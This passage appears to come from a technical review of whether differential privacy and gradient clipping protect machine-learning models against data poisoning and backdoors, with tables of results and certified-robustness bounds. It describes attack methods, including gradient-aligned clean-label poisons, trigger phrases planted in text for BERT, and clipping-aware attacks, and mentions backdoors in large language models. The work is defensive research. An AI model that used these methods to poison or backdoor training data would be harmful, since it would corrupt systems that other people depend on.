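A value of 1 means the defended model does as badly on the target as an undefended one, 0 means the defense has fully repaired the damage, and anything above 1 means the defense has made things worse. Friendly fire measures the harm a defense does elsewhere, as the probability that it raises the loss on some chosen part of the data by more than a threshold $T$, with or without an attack.

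Oprea and Jagielski tested a simple targeted attack that replaces five training examples with five mislabeled copies of the target. They tried it on 100 targets, one at a time, with models trained to tell 3s from 5s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For private training they used logistic regression with objective perturbation, which becomes ordinary training as $\varepsilon$ grows. This method doesn't clip gradients, so any effect comes from the privacy mechanism. In a separate experiment they used gradient descent with clipping and no noise.

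| Training method | Setting | Accuracy | Vulnerability, 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective perturbation | ε = 0.5 | 91.4% | 10.41 | 27.28 | 88.02 |
| Objective perturbation | ε = 1 | 94.9% | 9.14 | 16.52 | 57.76 |
| Objective perturbation | ε = 2 | 97.2% | 7.07 | 9.23 | 41.87 |
| Clipping, no noise | C = 0.05 | 88.0% | 1.09 | 5.67 | 21.06 |
| Clipping, no noise | C = 0.1 | 93.0% | 0.01 | 1.95 | 5.00 |
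| Clipping, no noise | C = 0.2 | 94.7% | −0.50 | 0.24 | 2.08 |
| Clipping, no noise | C = 0.4 | 95.3% | −0.57 | 0.94 | 3.50 |

The private models were far more vulnerable than ordinary ones, and stronger privacy increased their vulnerability. Friendly fire also increased with privacy. At a threshold of 0.1, its median rose from 0.19 at $\varepsilon = 2$ to 0.37 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The pattern was the same but milder on a synthetic two-dimensional dataset, where median vulnerability rose from 1.16 at $\varepsilon = 2$ to 4.32 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

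The median of 27 is probably large partly because the denominator of $V$ is small, since five mislabelled images do little to an ordinary model trained on thousands. The numerator also includes any loss that the privacy noise would cause without poison. Oprea and Jagielski defend including this loss by arguing that a misclassified point is an error whether poison or privacy caused it.

They also found that poisoning and private training tend to harm the same points. They trained 250 private models and counted how often these classified each target correctly. The more often the models classified a target correctly, the less poisoning harmed it, with a correlation of −0.96 on the synthetic data and −0.83 on MNIST. This is a problem for using privacy to protect the points most vulnerable to poisoning, because private models also tend to misclassify those points most often.

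Clipping did better, but unevenly. At $C = 0.2$ it removed about three-quarters of the damage for the median target and beat ordinary training on 60% of targets. At $C = 0.4$ it beat ordinary training on only about half. With the two tightest limits, the median target was worse off than with no defense, and at $C = 0.05$ accuracy fell from 95.7% to 88%, because clipping this tight keeps the model from fitting even its clean data well. Friendly fire was much lower than with objective perturbation. Even at a threshold of 0.01, its median was 0.03 at $C = 0.4$ and zero at the three tighter limits.

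The two halves of the table also have different baselines. The ordinary model in the privacy experiment reached 100% accuracy, and the one in the clipping experiment reached 95.7%. Private models were therefore compared with a more accurate baseline, so the gap between 27 and 0.24 overstates the difference between noise and clipping.

All of this is consistent with the bound. Suppose an ordinary model has a loss of 0.02 on the target when trained on clean data and 0.05 when poisoned, while a private model goes from 0.50 to 0.55. The poison raises the private model's loss by a tenth, well within the group privacy limit. But the private model's vulnerability is (0.55 − 0.02) / (0.05 − 0.02), or about 18, mostly because its loss on the target was already high without the poison.

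Oprea and Jagielski suggest that the success of DP-SGD in Hong and colleagues' tests may come from clipping alone. That fits the Purchase-100 results, where clipping alone did almost as well against a single poison as clipping with a little noise. It fits less well with the attacks that used many poisons, because heavy noise stopped them but clipping did little against them.

Oprea and Jagielski's experiments don't establish what noise contributes to DP-SGD, because they never added noise to clipped gradients. Objective perturbation draws its noise once, before training, whereas DP-SGD draws fresh noise at every step. They mention that noise may affect training in ways the privacy guarantee doesn't capture. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* later looked at both clipping and noise, for backdoors. Oprea and Jagielski also left open how well clipping works against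 an attacker who plans for it.

### From a guarantee to a certificate

So far the privacy guarantee has looked too weak to explain the protection. But it can yield a certificate, a proof that a prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of training examples are poisoned. Clipping without noise gives no differential privacy, so it cannot yield a certificate this way.

The method is a vote. Train many models on the same data with the same private algorithm, each with fresh randomness, and predict the class that most of them choose. Let $p_1$ be the probability that a newly trained model chooses the leading class for a given input, and $p_2$ the probability that it chooses the runner-up. The models that choose a particular class form a set, so group privacy applies to each class. After $k$ poisons, the leading class keeps a probability of at least $e^{-k\varepsilon}p_1$, and the runner-up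 rises to at most $e^{k\varepsilon}p_2$. The vote survives if

$$e^{-k\varepsilon} p_1 > e^{k\varepsilon} p_2, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad k < \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{2\varepsilon}$$

With $p_1 = 0.95$, $p_2 = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the right-hand side is 2.94, so the prediction is safe from two poisoned examples. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the same vote would be safe from 14. The defender doesn't know $p_1$ and $p_2$, so has to estimate them by counting votes, with a margin for sampling error.

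The vote doesn't have to be private. Releasing a thousand models would reveal much more about the training data than releasing one, but the certificate relies only on the privacy guarantee for a single training run.

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2022) uses such a vote in federated learning, where many users' devices train one model together. There, $k$ is the number of malicious users instead of examples. *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to models trained on a central dataset with DP-SGD, which combines sampling, clipping and noise.

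### Tighter certificates for DP-SGD

The simple condition is overly conservative for DP-SGD. Applying a one-example guarantee $k$ times assumes the worst case at every step, even though DP-SGD trains on small random batches, most of which contain no poison. Liu and colleagues therefore worked out directly how far $k$ changed examples can shift the outcome of training. They measured the shift with Rényi differential privacy, which averages over possible outcomes and so tracks the effect of many training steps more precisely than a single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

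They trained 1,000 models each for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and 500 for CIFAR-10, each of these on 10,000 images. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certificate for at least $k$ poisons. On FashionMNIST they reported 52.21% at $k = 80$, compared with 27.23% for the best competing method. On CIFAR-10, the largest number of poisons that they could certify for any image was about twice that of earlier methods. More noise gave larger certificates but lower accuracy on clean data.

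These figures are probably too high. In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena and colleagues (2026) found an error in the group-privacy theorem of Liu and colleagues. The theorem assumes that $k$ changed examples can together shift the sum of clipped gradients by at most $C$, but each example can shift it by up to $C$, so together they can shift it by up to $kC$. Correcting the theorem requires dividing the noise multiplier by $k$, which reduces $\sigma = 3$ to 0.0375 for 80 poisoned examples.

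That correction goes too far in the opposite direction, because it treats a batch with one poison as if it held all 80. Saxena and colleagues avoid this by counting how many poisons land in each batch. With 80 poisons added to 60,000 images and random batches of about 128, 84% of steps contain no poison, about 14% contain one, and just over 1% contain two or more. A step with $j$ poisons can shift the sum by at most $jC$, so the total effect is a weighted mixture of mostly small shifts.

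They then replace the single pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ with a privacy profile, a function $\delta(\varepsilon)$ that gives the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$. The prediction is safe if

$$\max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(p_1 - \delta(\varepsilon)\bigr) + \max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(1 - p_2 - \delta(\varepsilon)\bigr) > 1$$

Here $\delta(\varepsilon)$ is the profile for $k$ changes, and the condition must hold for every way of dividing these into additions and removals. The first term is the lowest probability the leading class can fall to, and the second is 1 minus the highest probability the runner-up can reach. With the profile, the defender can choose the most favorable $\varepsilon$ for each term, including negative values. In the example with $p_1 = 0.95$ and a pure privacy budget of 0.5, this raises the certificate from two poisons to four.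 With four poisons, the share of models that don't choose the leading class can grow from 5% to at most $0.05 \times e^{2}$, or 37%, which is still a minority.

In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Saxena and colleagues took a ResNet-18 image classifier pretrained on a much larger set of photographs and trained it further with DP-SGD at $C = 1$ and $\sigma = 3$, for eight epochs in the main tests. Their method certified more than accounting based on Rényi privacy did, but its certificates weakened as training went on, because each further epoch gives the poisoned examples more chances to affect the model. The noise level was 300 times the one Hong and colleagues used in their best single-poison setting on Purchase-100, so the certified models and the 2020 models are hardly the same defense, even though both use DP-SGD.

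Certificates don't require differential privacy, clipping or gradient noise. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which both groups used for comparison, splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote. Each added poisoned example enters only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 95 of 100 models agree and the other five choose the same rival class, an attacker needs at least 45 poisoned examples to force a tie. However, each model trains on only a hundredth of the data, which usually lowers its accuracy and narrows the voting margin.

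### Noise on the data instead of the gradients

The certificates described so far hold for one fixed test input, but a backdoor attacker also changes that input by adding a trigger. Saxena and colleagues therefore add random noise to the test image as well. The proof then holds for any trigger that changes the image by no more than a certain $\ell_2$ norm, which a large, bright patch may exceed.

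In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) randomize only the data, not the gradients. They train multiple models, each on a random sample of the training set with noise added to the features and some labels randomly changed. Each model classifies a noisy copy of the test input, and the models vote on the prediction. The robustness proof relies only on this randomization, so the defender can use any training algorithm.

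Rose and Oprea's certificates separate four things an attacker might control: how many training examples to alter, and how far to change their features, their labels and the test input. This suits clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters images only slightly. A DP-SGD certificate is no stronger against such small changes, because it assumes that a poisoned example can produce any gradient up to length $C$. However, DP-SGD certificates such as those of Saxena and colleagues cover attackers who add or remove training examples, whereas Rose and Oprea's cover only attackers who replace them.

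## Does the defense survive stronger attacks, and what does it cost?

DP-SGD had mixed results in the tests that followed the 2020 paper. It worked well against backdoors in many text classifiers and in an image classifier built on a pretrained network, usually lowering accuracy by about five points or less. In tests of clean-label targeted attacks on image networks trained from scratch, it lowered accuracy by ten points or more, and attackers who knew about the defense regained some of their lost success. But at least two of those from-scratch tests clipped the gradient of each whole batch instead of each example's gradient, so they left out the part of DP-SGD most likely to help.

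### Clean-label attacks on networks trained from scratch

Poison Frogs, the targeted attack in the 2020 tests, works best when most of the network's weights are frozen. *Witches' Brew* introduced an attack on networks trained from scratch. It slightly alters correctly labeled images so that their combined gradient points in the same direction as the gradient the target image would produce if it had the wrong label. Training on the altered images therefore teaches the network to misclassify the target.

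With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images altered, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time against ResNet-18, a standard image network. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, altering 0.05% of the images gave an 80% success rate. Outlier removal hardly helped. A filter that deleted 500 CIFAR-10 images caught 248 poisons, while random deletion would have caught 200.

The attack poses a problem for gradient shaping because it relies on the direction of the gradients rather than their length. Its success rate fell from 91% to 61% when the poisons also had to match the length of the target's gradient.

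Geiping, Fowl and their co-authors tested DP-SGD by fixing the clipping norm at 1 and raising only the noise. The attack's success rate fell below 15% only after the network had lost more than 20 points of accuracy. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker knew the noise level.

### Clipping the batch instead of the example

There is a flaw in this test, which an appendix to *Witches' Brew* discloses. To save computation, the experiment averaged the gradients first and clipped the result:

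$$\bar{g} = g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g \rVert_2}\right), \qquad g = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} g_i$$

Batch clipping, like the 2020 pseudocode, leaves the poison's share unchanged. In the earlier batch of 99 clean gradients of length 1 and one opposing poison gradient of length 7.5, the average has length (99 − 7.5)/100 = 0.915, so batch clipping at $C = 1$ has no effect and the poison's share stays at 7%. At $C = 0.5$, every gradient shrinks by about 45%, so the share is still 7%. Clipping each example's gradient at 1 would cut the share to 1%.

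In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) clipped gradients in the same way because ResNet-18 uses batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal values for each image by averages over the whole batch. The output for one image then depends on all the others in the batch, so no image has a separate gradient to clip. Per-example clipping requires replacing those layers first.

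These were effectively tests of gradient noise. They are good evidence that noise strong enough to stop the attack also seriously damages accuracy, but they provide little evidence about how DP-SGD with per-example clipping would perform. The privacy guarantee is also weaker, because one changed example can reverse the whole clipped gradient, so the same noise hides much less.

Proper clipping alone probably would not have stopped the attack. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, 500 images push the model in a coordinated direction, and in the 2020 tests clipping alone hardly lowered the success rate once the attacker could add several poisons. The poisons also may not have especially long gradients. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) found that the smallest group of poisons able to carry such an attack was about 8% of them, and that these were not the examples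 with the highest loss. Since high loss and long gradients usually go together, clipping might not have shortened these poisons' gradients much more than those of clean examples.

### Comparison with data augmentation

*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) uses the same attack as its main test. Data augmentation means training on modified copies of the images. Mixup averages two images and their labels, cutout blacks out a patch, and CutMix fills the patch with a piece of another image. MaxUp makes several modified copies and trains on the one with the highest loss.

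All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. In the adaptive column, the attacker knew the defense when designing the poison.

| Defense | Ordinary attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.33% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
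| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |

The stronger noise almost eliminated the ordinary attack but lowered accuracy by about ten points. Against the adaptive attack, MaxUp did better than DP-SGD and kept four more points of accuracy. But the paper's title overstates the result, because the adaptive attack still succeeded at least 60% of the time against the augmentations that barely reduced accuracy, and MaxUp lowered accuracy by six points.

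These figures look better for DP-SGD than the loss of more than 20 points reported in *Witches' Brew*. The results are consistent if the *Witches' Brew* figure refers to the attacker who knew the noise level, since 40% of adaptive attacks still succeeded here after a ten-point loss.

The noise settings in the table may also be larger than they look. Standard DP-SGD divides its noise by the batch size. If Borgnia and colleagues instead added theirs directly to the averaged gradient, as one would after batch-level clipping, then 0.05 with batches of 128 and $C = 1$ corresponds to a noise multiplier of 6.4, compared with a maximum of 4 in the 2020 targeted tests.

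Borgnia and colleagues' 2021 paper makes DP-SGD look worse than it was. It compares an attack success rate of 86.25% under DP-SGD, at the weak noise level of 0.01, with 5% under four-image mixup. The DP-SGD figure matches the previous year's result against an *adaptive* attack, while the mixup figure matches that year's result against an ordinary one. The adaptive attack had succeeded 55% of the time against four-image mixup. More usefully, the 2021 paper also found that adding enough noise to the images themselves, on top of MaxUp, stopped the adaptive attack completely.

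### Using gradients to filter

Yang and colleagues ran DP-SGD on 100 public datasets poisoned by the same attack, with smaller changes to the images. Over 200 epochs of training, DP-SGD cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 2% but lowered accuracy from 94.95% to 80.71%. Over 40 epochs, it lowered accuracy from 92.48% to 70.34%.

On another ResNet-18, the long run took 83 minutes with DP-SGD and 78 without. Computing a gradient for every example normally slows training much more than that, so the clipping was probably at the batch level again.

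Yang and colleagues' own defense, EPIC, also uses gradients. Every few epochs it drops the examples whose gradients resemble no others in their class. In the 200-epoch setting, its mildest version reduced the attack's success rate to 2.3% and kept accuracy at 92.50%. This supports the original idea that gradients can be used to detect poison, but here deleting a few suspicious examples reduced accuracy much less than restraining the gradients of all examples. Unlike DP-SGD, EPIC has not been tested against an adaptive attack. Yang and colleagues argued that such an attack would be difficult and left the question to future work.

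### Attacks that ruin accuracy

The worst result for DP-SGD comes from an indiscriminate attack in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021). The attack slightly altered every CIFAR-10 training image so that another network mistook it for a different class, but kept the correct labels. Data owners could use such changes to make published pictures useless for training.

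A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images reached 7.25% accuracy on clean ones, worse than the 10% expected from guessing. DP-SGD with a clipping norm of 1.0 and noise of 0.005 raised this to 24.61%, compared with 94.56% for a network trained on clean data. Mixup reached 15.86%. Only adversarial training did well, at 83.01%. Adversarial training alters each image again each time it is used, to fool the current network, and this teaches the network to ignore small changes.

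Gradient shaping was unlikely to work here because every example in every batch was poisoned. The result doesn't apply to an attacker who controls only part of the data, but the attack is weak in that case. When half the images were altered, an undefended network reached 92.20% accuracy, only slightly below the 92.48% it reached when trained on the clean half alone.

### Attacks that anticipate clipping

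The people who designed the attacks in the 2020 paper had no reason to keep gradient norms small. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, by Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, examines attackers who expect clipping.

Researchers who wanted to measure privacy, rather than defend a model, trained many models with and without a few poisoned examples and checked how reliably they could tell the two groups apart. The more reliably they can do so, the higher the lower bound they can place on $\varepsilon$. Once gradients were clipped, a basic backdoor attack on FashionMNIST was nearly useless for this. Even with no noise, which makes the true $\varepsilon$ infinite, the attack could show only that $\varepsilon$ was at least 0.11.

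Older attacks of this kind need large gradients, because their effect has to stand out from the variation between training runs. Jagielski and his co-authors found that small gradients are enough if they are distinctive. Their clipping-aware attack gave lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ about ten times as high as those from previous methods, including against full DP-SGD. The bounds were within a factor of about ten of the theoretical maximum.

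This is a problem for a defense that works mainly by limiting gradient length. But it doesn't prove that the attack would do harm, because a poison can leave a detectable trace in a model without making it misclassify anything the attacker cares about.

### Backdoors in image classifiers

In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong tested DP-SGD against a backdoor on CIFAR-10, a test missing from the 2020 experiments. They trained only the final classification layers of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which is much easier to do privately than training a whole network. The attacker pasted a small patch onto images from one class, the base class, and relabeled them as another class.

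Without a defense, the network had 91.24% accuracy, and the backdoor worked on 98.1% of triggered test images. DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 2$ reached 88.67% accuracy and held the backdoor's success rate to 1% or less. These success rates aren't directly comparable, however, because the undefended network trained with half the base class poisoned (2,500 images) and the DP-SGD network with a tenth of it (500 images). Poisoning more images raised the success rate under every defense compared. Still, the modest accuracy loss of about 2.6 points is a real achievement with 1% of the training data poisoned.

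How well DP-SGD worked depended heavily on ordinary training choices. More noise lowered both accuracy and attack success, but at different rates for different optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into updates). Changing the clipping norm had irregular effects. Plain SGD with a low learning rate behaved oddly at small clipping norms under heavy noise, and Razmi and his co-authors suspect that the network then barely learned the ordinary images but still picked up the repetitive trigger. They conclude that the norm is hard to choose without knowing the attack. They chose their own settings after seeing attack results, as Hong and colleagues had.

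Against the larger attack, a version of PATE with no privacy guarantee gave the best trade-off of all the methods, including DP-SGD. PATE is another private training algorithm. It splits the data among many "teacher" models, here 200, and trains a "student" model on the labels they vote for. This version left out the noise that PATE normally adds to the votes and dropped images on which too few teachers agreed. A patch that appears in only a few of each teacher's images rarely wins a large majority of the votes, much as in Deep Partition Aggregation. Against the smaller attack, noiseless PATE reached 85.02% accuracy, which was lower than DP-SGD's. It also needs a separate set of images for the student.

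### Backdoors in text classifiers

The main favorable replication of gradient shaping is *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021). They clipped each example's gradient separately, as the theory requires. They trained three models each on film reviews (IMDb), encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) and short factual questions (TREC): a simple average of word vectors, a convolutional network, and BERT, a pretrained language model with 109 million parameters.

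The attacker poisoned between 0.09% and 0.4% of the training data by putting the phrase "differential privacy" in front of texts and giving them the wrong label. In six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, Xu and colleagues got the attack success rate below 5% while losing about five points of accuracy or less. The three failures were all on TREC, whose questions average 11 words, so the trigger makes up a much larger part of each text.

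The results for clipping alone show how abruptly the protection can set in:

| Model and data | Clipping norm | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, DBPedia | 10⁻⁴ | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| Convolutional, DBPedia | 10⁻⁵ | 98.5% | 0.2% |
| BERT, IMDb | 10⁻⁴ | 87.4% | 50.1% |
| BERT, IMDb | 10⁻⁵ | 84.8% | about 0% |
| BERT, TREC | 10⁻⁶ | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| BERT, TREC | 10⁻⁷ | 62.0% | 16.0% |

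On DBPedia, accuracy was the same at a clipping norm that stopped the attack as at one that did nothing, so a defender could not tell them apart by accuracy alone. Tightening the norm until accuracy began to fall would have stopped the attack on DBPedia but not on TREC, where accuracy collapsed while the attack still worked.

These clipping norms are tiny, which complicates the explanation. If nearly every gradient is already longer than $C$, lowering $C$ only shrinks the steps. Some of the protection may therefore come from slower learning, with training ending before the model learns the trigger.

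Noise alone also worked in several cases. With BERT on DBPedia, a noise setting of 0.01 reduced the attack success rate to zero at 99.1% accuracy. This is evidence against Oprea and Jagielski's suggestion that clipping accounts for the defense's whole effect. Xu and colleagues also combined the two on BERT, at settings where neither did much alone. On TREC, the attack success rate was 95.1% with clipping, 80.2% with noise, and 30.8% with both, where accuracy was 87.4%. The combination also helped on the other two datasets, but a tighter clipping norm without noise worked better there.

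The defense was weaker when the attacker used the model's own gradients to choose the trigger words. At a clipping norm of 10⁻⁶, this attack on the convolutional DBPedia model succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the fixed phrase. Lowering the norm to 10⁻⁷ stopped the attack but reduced accuracy by about two points. This attacker knew the model but did not design the attack around clipping or noise.

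For today's much larger language models, the number of poisons matters as well as their strength. Researchers found in 2025 that a near-constant number of poisoned documents can backdoor language models of different sizes. Larger models usually train on more text, so the same documents make up a smaller share of it. If the poison works despite its small share because its gradients are long, clipping should help. But the trigger could instead be so rare in clean text that no clean examples counteract the poison, which may then succeed even if each poisoned document has no more weight than any other. The experiments with BERT can't settle this because they used a far smaller model that only classifies text.

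### Time, and the reach of the tests

The defense also slows training. Xu and colleagues needed an average of 28.7 epochs with a clipping norm of 10⁻⁶, about 3.2 times the 8.9 needed with ordinary training. Each epoch also takes longer with per-example gradients. In the backdoor tests on CIFAR-10, DP-SGD took 140 seconds, while ALIBI, a method that adds noise only to the labels, took 59. ALIBI was also slightly more accurate, at 89.53%, and the backdoor again succeeded at most 1% of the time. The 81-second difference is trivial when only the last layers need training, but a similar ratio would add a lot of time for a large model trained from scratch.

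Most of these image results come from CIFAR-10, and success there is a poor predictor of success on larger problems. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that over 73% of the defenses had been tested on CIFAR-10 or the even simpler MNIST, and about 20% on ImageNet. Only about 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker. They also tested 16 defenses, not including DP-SGD, and only one kept both high accuracy and a low attack success rate on ImageNet.
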